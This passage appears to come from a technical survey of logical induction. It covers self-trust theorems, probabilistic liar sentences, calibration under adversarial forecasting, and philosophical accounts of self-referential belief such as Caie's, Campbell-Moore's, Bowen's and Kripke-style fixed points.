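The lim inf of a sequence is its lowest limit point, and the lim sup is its highest. The expression sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n) is the highest level that the price of φ_n reaches or approaches from day n on, and inf_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n) is the lowest. The first half rules out early prices that are repeatedly too low, since a trader could buy early and sell later at the higher price. The second half likewise rules out early prices that are repeatedly too high.

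The same result holds for portfolios of logically uncertain variables. The proof of No Expected Net Update takes three steps:

1. On day f(n), the inductor has nearly accurate expectations about its own current prices, so P_{f(n)}(φ_n) is close to its expected value for "P_{f(n)}(φ_n)".
2. That description can name the day by its digits or by the program for f. Γ proves that these are the same day, so the expected values agree in the limit.
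3. Consider a portfolio that contains φ_n and owes the value of "P_{f(n)}(φ_n)". By the first two steps, its expected value on day f(n) tends to 0. The highest expected value from day n on is therefore at least about 0, and the lowest is at most about 0. By Preemptive Learning, the expected value on day n tends to 0 too.

### A liar sentence about a later day

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ζ_n for each n such that Γ proves

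ζ_n ↔ (P_{f(n)}(ζ_n) < 0.5).

The truth of ζ_n depends only on its price on day f(n), and on that day ζ_n is an ordinary liar sentence about the current price. If f is strictly increasing, we can apply Paradox Resistance to a list with one liar sentence for each day m. If m = f(n) for some n, the sentence is ζ_n; otherwise it is the usual liar sentence with threshold 0.5. A program can write down this list in polynomial time, and the mth sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own price on day m is below 0.5. The price of the mth sentence on day m therefore converges to 0.5, so P_{f(n)}(ζ_n) does too.

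Preemptive Learning then gives the price on day n. Each ζ_n will later cost about 50 cents, so its highest price from day n on is at least about 50 cents, and its lowest is at most about 50 cents. Both the lim inf and the lim sup of P_n(ζ_n) must then equal 0.5, and so

P_n(ζ_n) → 0.5.

The inductor also learns the reason, which is that its price on day f(n) will lie between 49 and 51 cents. Γ proves this for large n, so the inductor's price for this claim on day n approaches 1.

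By a much later day g(n), traders have had time to compute P_{f(n)}(ζ_n) and see whether ζ_n is true, so the price of ζ_n is near $1 or near $0. By the No Expected Net Update theorem, the inductor's expected price is about 50 cents for both day f(n) and day g(n). It is nearly certain of that price for day f(n), but for day g(n) it is averaging two almost equally likely outcomes, a price near $1 and a price near $0.

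### The Self-Trust theorem

Trust requires more than an accurate average. Someone could expect no net change in her opinion and still think she will be wrong whenever she becomes confident. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner working on a hard problem should also expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her current ones. They trace this requirement to David Hilbert's search for a logic that could be used to justify its own methods, and note that Gödel, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1934 that systems of formal proof cannot meet strong forms of it.

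Their **Self-Trust** theorem needs a variable 1(φ), which equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. It also needs a continuous indicator for the claim that the later price will be above some threshold p_n:

α_n = Ind_{δ_n}(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n).

The margins δ_n are positive rational numbers that a program can write down in polynomial time. The thresholds p_n may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. The theorem states that, in the limit,

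E_n("1(φ_n) × α_n") ≥ p_n × E_n("α_n").

More exactly, the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that tends to 0.

One can read this as a claim about an order placed on day n for day f(n). The order buys α_n shares of φ_n at p_n dollars each, where α_n is zero unless the price on day f(n) is above p_n. The inductor's expected profit from this order is at least zero, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

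Suppose φ_n has a price of 30 cents today, and the inductor gives a 20% chance to a price clearly above 95 cents on day f(n), with almost no chance of a price inside the indicator's margin. E_n("α_n") is then about 0.2, so E_n("1(φ_n) × α_n") must be at least about 0.19. Dividing the second by the first gives φ_n a probability of at least 95% if its later price is above 95 cents, even though its price today is only 30 cents. The other 80% of cases contribute at most 0.11 to today's price of 0.30, so φ_n has a probability of at most about 14% if its later price is not above 95 cents.

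In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. On day f(n), α_n is 0 unless the price is above p_n. So P_{f(n)}(φ_n) × α_n is at least p_n × α_n.
2. On that day, α_n depends continuously on the current prices, so traders can multiply their orders by it. They can therefore force the expected value of "1(φ_n) × α_n" toward P_{f(n)}(φ_n) × α_n, and the expected value of "α_n" toward α_n.
3. The inequality in the theorem therefore holds for expected values on day f(n), up to a vanishing error.
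4. Preemptive Learning carries it back to day n.

A related theorem, **No Expected Net Update under Conditionals**, allows any weight w_{f(n)} between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n):

E_n("X_n × w_{f(n)}") − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n) × w_{f(n)}") → 0.

If X_n is 1(φ_n) and the weight is the later price of φ_n, this implies that the inductor expects its later price to be at least as accurate as today's. A price's error here is its squared distance from the truth value. If today's price is 0.3, its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The later price's expected error is lower by that price's variance, which is its expected squared distance from today's price. If the later price will be about 0.95 with probability 0.2 and about 0.14 otherwise, the expected error falls to about 0.10. For ζ_n and day f(n), the inductor expects no improvement, because it already assigns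 a probability near 1 to the price being close to 50 cents that day.

### Why exact trust would be a mistake

It may seem simpler to replace the continuous indicator with a yes-or-no test and require that

P_n("φ_n and P_{f(n)}(φ_n) ≥ 0.5") ≥ 0.5 × P_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n) ≥ 0.5")

in the limit. ζ_n is a counterexample. If its price on day f(n) is 0.5 or more, ζ_n is false, so Γ refutes the conjunction on the left, and the price of that conjunction tends to 0. The claim on the right is provably equivalent to "not ζ_n", so its price tends to 0.5, which makes the right side 0.25. The requirement would be that 0 is at least 0.25.

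An order to buy a share of ζ_n for 50 cents if its later price is 50 cents or more would be filled only when ζ_n is false. It would lose 50 cents about half the time, for an expected value of −25 cents, so the inductor is right not to trust its later price in this case.

The proof fails at step 2. Let β_n be 1 if the price of ζ_n on day f(n) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Whenever β_n is 1, P_{f(n)}(ζ_n) × β_n is about 0.5, but the expected value of "1(ζ_n) × β_n" is close to 0, because Γ proves that this product is 0. To remove this difference, traders would need orders that change abruptly at a price of 50 cents, which the continuity requirement forbids.

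For large n, the inductor has these beliefs about ζ_n on day n:

| Supposition about the price on day f(n) | Probability of the supposition | Probability of ζ_n given the supposition |
|---|---|---|
| It is below 0.5 | about 0.5 | close to 1 |
| It is 0.5 or more | about 0.5 | close to 0 |
| It is between 0.49 and 0.51 | close to 1 | about 0.5 |

The first two rows average to 0.5, as No Expected Net Update requires. The third row agrees with the Self-Trust theorem. With a threshold of 0.49 and a margin of 0.005, the indicator is eventually 1, and the theorem requires only that ζ_n have a probability of at least about 0.49. With a threshold of exactly 0.5, the theorem holds trivially. The later price comes so close to 0.5 that the indicator's expected value tends to 0, so both sides of the inequality also tend to 0.

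Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor answers "very low" if the later price is supposed to be exactly 0.5, and "roughly 0.5" if it is supposed to be extremely close to 0.5. The continuous indicator gives the second answer. This is compatible with the first, because no continuous function of the price can single out one exact value. The first answer needs a qualification because, although the price of "ζ_n is true and its later price is exactly 0.5" tends to 0, the price of "its later price is exactly 0.5" might too, and then the theorems don't determine their ratio. The second row of the table avoids this problem, because the price of its supposition stays near 0.5.

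The inductor can judge ζ_n better today, given one fact about day f(n), than on day f(n) itself. This is because today's conditional probability has no effect on whether ζ_n is true, while the price on day f(n) determines it. If the inductor moved that price toward 0 because it was 0.5 or more, it would make ζ_n true.

The failure is limited to the day that ζ_n mentions. By the much later day g(n), traders have settled whether ζ_n is true, so a price of 0.5 or more on that day is a reliable sign that it is, and even the exact test works.

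### Exact deference is inconsistent for anyone

Philosophers had stated exact versions of this principle long before logical induction. In general form, they require one set of probabilities, A, to defer to another, B. If B contains a person's own future degrees of belief, this is Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle of 1984. If B contains objective chances, it is David Lewis's principal principle of 1980. Campbell-Moore shows that the exact requirement is inconsistent once the language contains sentences about their own probability. She uses two consequences of deference:

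- Given that B's probability for φ is at least 1/2, A's probability for φ is at least 1/2.
- Given that B's probability for φ is not at least 1/2, A's probability for φ is not at least 1/2 either.

Let π be provably equivalent to "B's probability for π is not at least 1/2".

- Suppose A gives π a probability above 0. A's probability for π given π is 1. But π is equivalent to the supposition in the second requirement, so this probability should be below 1/2.
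- Suppose A gives π a probability of 0. A then gives "not π" a positive probability, and A's probability for π given "not π" is 0. But "not π" is equivalent to the supposition in the first requirement, so this probability should be at least 1/2.

The argument assumes a few basic laws of conditional probability for A and nothing about B, which could be a perfect expert or a list of random numbers. The conflict therefore arises because π is about B's opinion, not because of any weakness in the later opinions. An exact report of B's opinion reveals whether π is true, and A must accept what the report implies even where B's opinion differs.

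The first two rows of the table show an inductor violating both requirements for ζ_n, as it must for its prices to obey the laws of probability in the long run. The inductor still satisfies the approximate version, because any condition in the Self-Trust theorem about which side of 0.5 the later price is on includes a margin.

Campbell-Moore also warns against reading such conditional probabilities as predictions of what someone would believe after learning the condition. Suppose someone is certain that her degree of belief in heads is 1/2. If she learns that the coin landed heads, she becomes certain of heads. But before she learns this, the ratio formula gives probability 0 to "I am certain of heads" given heads, because she is sure that she isn't certain. Sentences about an inductor avoid part of this ambiguity by naming a program and a day. Still, adding "P_{f(n)}(ζ_n) ≥ 0.5" to the theorems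 would produce a different market with its own prices, while ζ_n would still be about the original market. The conditional probabilities in the table describe what the original inductor's prices imply under a supposition.

### How far the trust extends

Like the other guarantees, Self-Trust holds only in the limit, with no known day by which the error is small. It is also weak for suppositions that the inductor considers very unlikely. If the expected value of α_n tends to 0, both sides of the inequality also tend to 0, and the theorem doesn't constrain their ratio. For example, if the inductor gives a chance of 1/n to a later price above 95 cents, the theorem allows it to give φ_n a probability of only 10% on that supposition, because the shortfall of 0.85/n tends to 0.

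The later day must also be computable. Garrabrant asked, but left open, whether some inductor over Peano arithmetic could similarly trust its limiting prices, which no program can compute. In reply, a commenter sketched a proof that assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent doesn't change, in the long run, the price the inductor expects on a computable later day. If the proof is correct, the doubt about consistency that distorts the inductor's beliefs about the limit doesn't affect the kind of trust that the theorem establishes.

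A decision-maker could trust a logical inductor's prices and still not know how to act on them. The inductor only assigns probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to use them to make decisions. Someone who chose actions by the probability of a good result given each action would need reliable probabilities even for actions they almost never take. For those actions, the price of "I take this action" is close to 0, and dividing by it can turn a tiny pricing error into a large error in the probability of a good result.

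## Can anyone profit from these prices, and would that make them irrational?

Each day's liar sentence is badly mispriced on that day, and anyone who knows whether the price is too high or too low can make money from it. With a threshold of 0.8, the gain on late days is about 20 cents if χ_n is true and about 80 cents if it is false.

If 80% of the sentences are true, someone who buys every day or sells every day breaks even on average. But someone who knows each day whether the price is above or below 80 cents never loses, and gains 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 cents a day on average.

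### Who can collect the 32 cents

A trader could try to react to the price itself, but its order has to change continuously with the price, and the price is too close to the threshold for that to work. It could instead try to compute the price in advance by running the inductor's program. If it found that the price would be below 80 cents, it could order one share at any price, which is allowed because a constant order is continuous. But the trader doesn't have enough time to run the program before placing its order.

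Polynomial-time traders never have enough time to compute a logical inductor's prices for its own liar sentences. Suppose a program could compute P_n(χ_n) in polynomial time. For each n, it could then write down whichever of χ_n and "not χ_n" is true. These sentences would form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so their prices would approach 1, and the price of χ_n on day n would eventually always be near 1 or 0. But by Paradox Resistance, that price approaches 0.8, so no such program exists.

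A trader with more running time can profit by computing the price in advance and trading one liar sentence at a time. It never risks more than a dollar and its gains have no limit, so it meets every condition for exploiting the inductor except the limit on running time.

### Two good inductors with a bad average

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant used liar sentences to show that it is not always one, even though neither inductor's prices can be exploited.

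Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and let χ_n now be its liar sentence with threshold 1/2. The proof goes as follows:

1. By Paradox Resistance, P_n(χ_n) converges to 1/2.
2. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P_n(χ_n). Build a second inductor, P′, with the standard algorithm, but let TradingFirm include every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the polynomial-time traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor.
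3. Some of the added traders have time to compute P_n(χ_n) by day n, and therefore to find out whether χ_n is true. If P′ kept mispricing χ_n, one of them would exploit it. So the gap between P′_n(χ_n) and the truth value of χ_n tends to 0.
4. The average of the two prices is therefore close to 3/4 when χ_n is true and close to 1/4 when it is false.

| χ_n is | Price in P | Price in P′ | Average | Right trade at the average | Gain |
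|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | about 0.50 | about 1 | about 0.75 | buy | about 0.25 |
| false | about 0.50 | about 0 | about 0.25 | sell | about 0.25 |

A very simple trader can exploit the averaged market. If x is the average price, it orders

Ind_0.1(x > 0.6) − Ind_0.1(x < 0.4)

shares, which is one full share bought at 75 cents or sold at 25 cents. It waits for each sentence to be settled before trading again, and gains about 25 cents every time. This trader could never work out in time whether χ_n is true, but it doesn't need to, because the average price gives the answer away.

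χ_n is a liar sentence only for P. For P′ and for the averaged market, it is an ordinary claim about the output of some other program. The example also depends on P's traders not seeing the prices in P′. If they could see them, they would buy χ_n for 50 cents whenever it cost nearly a dollar in P′, and the two prices could not stay apart.

### A threshold price is relative to the traders

P and P′ both meet the logical induction criterion, yet on late days one prices χ_n at about 50 cents and the other at nearly $1 or nearly $0. So χ_n has no single rational price. A price near the threshold is right only for a market whose traders can't compute that price.

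P′ also prices its own liar sentences near the threshold. A third inductor with still slower traders could price them correctly, and so on without end, because every inductor is a program that takes some definite time to run. At each level, the extra computing power helps the inductor price the liar sentences of the levels below, but not its own.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework isn't tied to polynomial-time traders, and that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. But they warn that a market made for linear-time traders would lose some of the properties they prove.

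### Forecasting the weather for a hostile rain-maker

Statisticians encountered a version of this problem long before logical induction. A weather forecaster is **calibrated** if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) gives a definition that goes back to Philip Dawid. It requires that, for every interval of forecasts, the calibration error on the days when the forecast falls in that interval tends to zero.

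In 1985, David Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. The counterexample is a climate in which it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. "It will rain" is then a liar sentence with threshold 0.5, and the forecaster is in the same position as the inductor.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra solved this problem in 1998 by choosing forecasts at random. The forecaster might, for example, announce 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The rain-maker may know these probabilities but must choose the weather without knowing which forecast was drawn. Foster and Vohra proved that suitable random forecasts are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

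This does not help with liar sentences. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, point out that the guarantee fails if the forecast "leaks" before the weather is decided, just as a good mixed strategy in a game stops working once the opponent knows which move it has produced. The same problem arises with a liar sentence about the announced price, because its truth depends on that price. If a market chose at random between 49 and 51 cents, the sentence "the announced price is below 50 cents" would be true whenever it chose 49 and false whenever it chose 51. A logical inductor doesn't choose its prices at random anyway, because it is a fixed program, and the liar sentence contains that program.

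### Weakening the test

The third approach keeps the forecasts deterministic and makes the test less sharp. Sham Kakade and Foster took it in 2004, and in 2005 so did Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*. They describe a game with three players. Each round goes as follows:

1. Skeptic announces a continuous function S_n, which gives the number of shares he will buy at each possible forecast (a negative number means that he sells).
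2. Forecaster announces a forecast p_n.
3. Reality announces an outcome y_n, which is 0 or 1.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by S_n(p_n) × (y_n − p_n).

Their main theorem is that Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing, and the proof takes three lines. If Skeptic's bet S_n is zero at some forecast, Forecaster announces that forecast. If S_n is always positive, Forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays 1 for something worth at most 1. If S_n is always negative, Forecaster announces 0. These are the only cases because S_n is continuous, and a continuous function that is never zero can't change sign.

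This is the Fixed Point Lemma for a market with a single sentence. But Reality settles each bet at the end of the round, while a trader in a logical inductor's market may wait an enormous number of days for a bet to settle.

Vovk and colleagues then apply their method to Dawid's climate. The forecasts converge to 0.5. It still rains after every forecast below 0.5 and stays dry after every other forecast, but no continuous test can detect this, and neither can an observer who measures the forecasts only to finite precision. The Paradox Resistance theorem, published eleven years later, has the same form.

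Foster and Hart explain why leaking the forecast does no harm here. The guarantee for deterministic forecasts holds for either outcome in every round, so it doesn't matter whether the rain-maker has seen the forecast. The guarantee for random forecasts holds only on average over the draw. They trace the difference to the mathematics, since deterministic forecasts come from a fixed point of a continuous function, and random forecasts come from an optimal mixed strategy in a two-person game.

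The two kinds of method are closely related. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives random forecasts from deterministic ones by "smearing" Skeptic's moves until they are continuous. To see how that can work, suppose the earlier trader, whose order jumps from buying one share to selling one at 50 cents, sees the price with a uniformly random error of up to 5 cents either way. At a true price of 52 cents, it sees a price below 50 cents three times in ten, so on average it sells 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 shares. At 50 cents its average order is zero. Its average order now changes gradually with the price instead of jumping. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), it is enough to randomize within arbitrarily small distances of a deterministic forecast.

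Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variant of their framework in which traders would not see the prices. Traders could only draw random truth values for sentences, with probabilities equal to the prices, and it would have to be almost certain that no trader exploits the market.

### How good the forecasts can be

These methods work without any insight into the weather. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes them as bookkeeping, in which each forecast corrects the errors of earlier ones. The paper's simplest example is a forecaster who always announces yesterday's outcome, 0 or 1, as today's probability. After T days, her average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at most 1/T, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing her forecast. In Dawid's climate, she would be wrong every day (rain after each forecast of 0, none after each forecast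 of 1), but her average forecast would still be within 1/T of the actual frequency.

Recent work has measured how well forecasters can do on harder tests. The classical calibration error after T rounds is computed by grouping the rounds by forecast, taking the absolute value of the total difference between outcomes and forecasts in each group, and adding up these values. Tiny changes to the forecasts can change it greatly. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a sequence with equally many 0s and 1s. Forecasting exactly 1/2 every time gives an error of zero, but adding a different tiny amount to each forecast puts every round in its own group, so the differences no longer cancel and the error grows in proportion to T.

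No deterministic forecaster can guarantee that the classical error grows more slowly than T, since Dawid's climate is always possible. For more than two decades, the best known upper bound on the expected error of random forecasts was of order T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount in 2025, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) is about reaching such a bound efficiently. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. The best known lower bound has an exponent of about 0.544, so the true rate is still unknown.

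For the continuous version, the rate is now known. One measure of the error is the calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. A deterministic method that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published in 2025 keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 over T rounds, whatever the outcomes. For a million rounds that is 2,001, or about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster can do better than order √T. Their proof uses an opponent that shifts the odds of each outcome in the direction of the errors so far. This makes it harder for the forecaster to cancel out past errors with slightly biased forecasts, as it could against fair coin flips.

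Logical inductors have no guarantee of this kind. The forecasting bounds apply to one fixed family of tests and to outcomes that arrive immediately, whereas an inductor has to avoid being exploited by any polynomial-time trader, on sentences that may take a very long time to settle.

### Caie's argument for incoherent beliefs

Forecasters can choose their test, while philosophers who study rational belief ask what someone should think about a liar sentence. The Dutch book argument makes guaranteed losses central to that debate.

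Caie argued in 2013 that the argument needs changing for such sentences. The usual version depends on what a person's bets would pay in every possible world. But if a sentence is about her own degree of belief, choosing that degree also settles whether the sentence is true. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie thinks the person should choose the beliefs that minimize her losses, counting only losses in the world that would be actual if she had those beliefs.

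Let π be true exactly when her degree of belief in π is below 1/2. If she believes it to degree 1/2, π is false. Suppose she values a $1 bet on each sentence at her degree of belief, and an opponent can take either side. These are her losses:

| Belief in π | Belief in "not π" | Loss on π | Loss on "not π" | Loss on the two as a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

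She can't reduce her loss on π below 50 cents, but given that π is false, she can avoid any loss on "not π" by being certain of it. If only bets on single sentences count, the second row is best, even though its two degrees of belief add up to 1.5, which breaks the laws of probability.

The result depends on the last column. Campbell-Moore shows that no degrees of belief minimize all three losses, and that counting combined bets shifts the best degrees of belief back toward ones that obey the laws of probability. If one adds up the three losses, every row totals a dollar. She also shows that Caie's approach, applied to accuracy instead of bets, can require negative degrees of belief, or different ones for logically equivalent sentences. Its answer also depends on how one measures inaccuracy. She rejects his changes to both the betting argument and the accuracy argument.

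The logical induction criterion rules out the second row too, for a more specific reason. If a market kept pricing its liar sentences at 50 cents and their negations at a dollar, a trader could sell one share of a liar sentence and one of its negation for $1.50 in total. Exactly one of the two shares pays out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 50 cents. The trader doesn't have to know which sentence is true, whereas the opponent in the first row can win only by knowing which side to take.

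With a threshold of 0.8, someone who wants the smallest possible loss on χ_n alone should price it just below 80 cents. At 79 cents, an opponent can win at most 21 cents, but at 80 cents the opponent can win 80. (There is no best price, because any price below 80 cents can be improved by moving closer to 80, so a rule to minimize the loss "if possible" gives no answer.) If the frequency settles, an inductor's price is at or above 80 cents on about a fifth of the days, and it loses an average of 32 cents a day to a perfectly informed opponent, compared with at most 21 cents a day for someone who always sets the price at 79 cents.

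| Policy for liar sentences | Daily loss to someone who can compute the price | Daily loss to someone who always buys |
|---|---|---|
| Always 79 cents | 21 cents | 21 cents |
| A logical inductor's prices | about 32 cents | about 0 |

The fixed price of 79 cents loses less money to the strongest opponent than the inductor's prices do. But it makes every liar sentence true, so anyone can exploit it by buying a share every day without calculating anything. The inductor suffers its larger losses only against opponents with more computing power than its traders.

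This may only partly answer Caie. His argument is about ideal reasoners, who know their own degrees of belief exactly and see at once what follows. No opponent could know more about their beliefs than they do, so the distinction between losses that are easy to inflict and those that are hard to inflict doesn't apply to them. The criterion gives a reasoner with limited computing power a reason to obey the laws of probability in the long run, but it doesn't settle what one with unlimited power should believe about a single sentence.

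Caie's earlier *Paradox and Belief* (2011) shows that one can instead keep all the plausible rules for rational belief by giving up some classical logic. Many logicians already say, for instance, that the ordinary liar is neither true nor false in the usual sense. Caie argues that they should allow the same for claims about what a rational person believes, so that "she believes the liar" has the same unusual status as the liar. This solution is not available for a logical inductor, because "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" is a decidable sentence of arithmetic.

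### Betting at odds other than one's beliefs

Campbell-Moore calls a sentence **undermining** if being certain of it would make it false and being certain of its negation would make it true. Probabilistic liars are undermining, but truth-tellers are not. Extending a result of Caie's, she proves that whatever someone's degrees of belief in an undermining sentence and its negation, a single $1 bet on one of the two can guarantee them a loss.

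An inductor can also face a guaranteed loss on any given day. But the result means that avoiding every guaranteed loss can't be a requirement of rationality, because nobody could meet it. A program can meet the logical induction criterion, which still rules out a great deal.

Campbell-Moore suggests that people should not bet at their degrees of belief in these cases. If someone has degree of belief 0 in π and knows this, she can work out that π is true, so she should be willing to pay up to a dollar for a bet that pays $1 if π is true. For a $1 bet on "the coin lands heads or π", she should also pay up to a dollar if her degree of belief in π is below 1/2. Otherwise π is false, and the bet is worth only as much as a bet on heads.

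Adopting these odds as her new beliefs would not remove the mismatch. If she moves her belief in π from 0 to 1, π becomes false and the fair odds drop to 0. If she then moves her belief back to 0, π becomes true again. Campbell-Moore concludes that no beliefs are stable under this policy and that she should perhaps accept the mismatch.

A logical inductor can't follow this advice, because its prices are by definition both its probabilities and the odds at which it trades. However, P′ does something very similar in the averaging counterexample. It prices the liar sentences of P near their truth values, so it offers the odds that Campbell-Moore would recommend to P. It can do this because its own prices don't affect whether those sentences are true. If P used these odds as its own prices, new liar sentences about the changed program would replace the old ones, and the problem would start again.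 The better odds therefore take longer to compute than the beliefs they are about, a drawback that her proposal doesn't have for ideal reasoners.

### Suspending judgement

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about the probabilistic liar. She treats suspending judgement as a definite attitude, which one can represent by an imprecise degree of belief (a set of probabilities instead of a single number). She uses this attitude to weaken the requirement that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

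Research on forecasting gives the idea some support. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) lets a forecaster announce a narrow interval, such as 49% to 51%, and judges her calibration by whichever end is closer to the outcome. She can then be calibrated without randomizing, even against an opponent who sees everything she does. Her average error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than the 1/√T that is the best possible rate for random forecasts.

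A small amount of imprecision is enough for calibration, but not for avoiding losses to a better-informed trader. A market could leave its probability imprecise by quoting two prices, a lower one at which it buys and a higher one at which it sells. Suppose it quotes 79 and 81 cents for a sentence that is true exactly when the market's lower quote is below 80 cents. The sentence is true, so anyone who can compute the quotes can buy a share for 81 cents and gain 19. As long as the lower quote is below 80 cents, the market is safe from such buyers only if its higher quote is a full dollar.

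The market could go further and quote $0 and $1, which amounts to refusing to trade, so nobody could profit. But the lower quote would then be below 80 cents, which makes the sentence provably true, so the market would be suspending judgement on something that follows from its own quotes. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, in which the solution to a paradox creates a new one. Bowen accepts that her account faces one and proposes that a rational person can respond by having indeterminate attitudes, so that there is no fact about whether the person suspends judgement. Even if a person's attitudes can be indeterminate in this way, the quotes that a program prints are determinate.

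## How does this compare with fixed-point theories of self-referential probability?

Indeterminacy is easier to defend when a sentence isn't about the output of a program. Kripke's theory of truth leaves the ordinary liar neither true nor false, and Campbell-Moore extends that theory to probability, so that a probabilistic liar gets a range of values instead of one. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that every sentence, including liar sentences, can instead have a single probability. Both theories and the inductor's algorithm use fixed points, but of different mappings.

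| Theory | The mapping takes | It returns | At a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | a list of prices for one day | the list, shifted in the direction of the traders' orders | the traders have nothing to gain |
| Kripke-style theories | a collection of verdicts on sentences | the verdicts that these justify | no new verdicts follow |
| Christiano and colleagues | one assignment of probabilities to all sentences | every assignment that describes it correctly | the assignment describes itself correctly |

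All three must avoid the same obstacle. Suppose a person knows every fact that doesn't depend on her own opinions, and let π be a liar about her own probabilities with threshold 1/2. The probability π should have, as a function of the probability she gives it, jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so this function has no fixed point. Campbell-Moore shows that even if she is uncertain about ordinary facts, the corresponding function never has a fixed point when there are finitely many possible worlds.

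The inductor's algorithm avoids the jump because its mapping, unlike those in the other two theories, leaves out truth. It instead balances traders' orders, which change continuously with prices.

### Adding verdicts until nothing changes

Campbell-Moore's construction starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world settles the ordinary facts, such as the colour of a ball, and has a list of weights that show how probable the person in that world finds each of the worlds. This leaves open the sentences that contain "true" or "probability". The construction begins with no verdicts at all and then accepts or rejects sentences, world by world, according to these rules:

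- Accept a sentence about ordinary facts if it is true in that world, and reject it if it is false.
- Accept "φ is true" after accepting φ, and reject it after rejecting φ.
- Accept "φ has a probability of at least r" once the worlds that accept φ weigh at least r in total. Reject it once the worlds that reject φ weigh more than 1 − r.
- Accept "φ or ψ" after accepting either part, and reject it after rejecting both.
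- Accept "not φ" after rejecting φ, and reject it after accepting φ.

A similar rule covers "some number has this property", which needs one accepted instance for acceptance and a rejection of every instance for rejection.

Suppose the person gives three worlds a weight of 1/3 each. So far, the construction has accepted ψ in the first world, rejected it in the second, and done neither in the third. It can now accept "ψ has a probability of at least 0.3", because the first world alone has a weight of 1/3. It can reject "at least 0.7", because the probability of ψ can't exceed 2/3 even if the third world is later added to the first. It can't yet accept or reject "at least 0.5", because that depends on the third world. At this stage the probability of ψ is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

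No rule depends on a verdict being absent, so a new verdict can lead to others but can never cancel an old one. The collection of verdicts therefore only grows, and it must eventually stop growing because it is limited to a fixed set of pairs of a world and a sentence. This can take infinitely many steps. For example, "0 = 0", "it is true that 0 = 0", "it is true that it is true that 0 = 0" and so on are each added one step after the one before, and the claim that all of them are true can be added only after the whole list. When no more verdicts can be added, the collection is a fixed point. It exists because the mapping only ever adds verdicts, whereas Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous mapping.

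The liar sentence π is "the probability of π is not at least 1/2". The construction can accept π in a world only after rejecting it in worlds with total weight more than 1/2, and can reject π only after accepting it in worlds with total weight at least 1/2. Since each decision about π requires an earlier one, the construction never accepts or rejects π in any world.

The lower end of a sentence's range is the weight of the worlds that accept it, and the upper end is 1 minus the weight of the worlds that reject it. For π, the process ends with a range from 0 to 1, which gives no information about how likely π is.

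Adding a verdict by hand doesn't help the person who considers only one world possible, because if one accepts π in that world, the rules require rejecting it too. For a truth-teller ("my probability is at least 1/2"), either verdict is consistent. The sentence is accepted in some fixed points, rejected in others, and left open in the smallest one, which the construction reaches from an empty start. Similarly, the prices of truth-tellers converge to 1 for some logical inductors and to 0 for others.

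### Which laws fail

Accepting "π or not π" would require accepting either π or its negation, which never happens. The probability of this tautology therefore also ranges from 0 to 1, as does that of the contradiction "π and not π". Some sentences that contain π avoid this problem. For example, "0 = 0 or π" has probability 1, because accepting "0 = 0" is enough to accept the whole sentence.

Some of ordinary probability theory survives. For any two sentences, the lower ends of the ranges obey the law

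low(φ) + low(ψ) = low(φ and ψ) + low(φ or ψ).

But the probabilities of a sentence and its negation no longer have to add up to 1. For π and "not π", both lower ends are 0. Campbell-Moore shows that the lower ends are still probabilities in a generalized sense, based on Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic instead of classical logic.

She argues that this is a small loss, because only problematic sentences get ranges and most of the sentences people want to use get single numbers. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a blog post about the paper by Christiano and colleagues, instead complains that three-valued theories leave many interesting sentences undefined, not just the paradoxes. Which of them is right depends on the kind of sentence. Claims about coins and urns are unaffected. But the generalization "every sentence of the form 'φ or not φ' has probability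 1" has an instance about π, and because that instance is open, the whole generalization is open too. In Campbell-Moore's final model, which uses classical logic and treats every unaccepted claim of the form "φ has a probability of at least r" as false, the generalization is false. The loss therefore mainly affects general statements about probability, which are a large part of what one would want such a language for.

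### A state made of several probability functions

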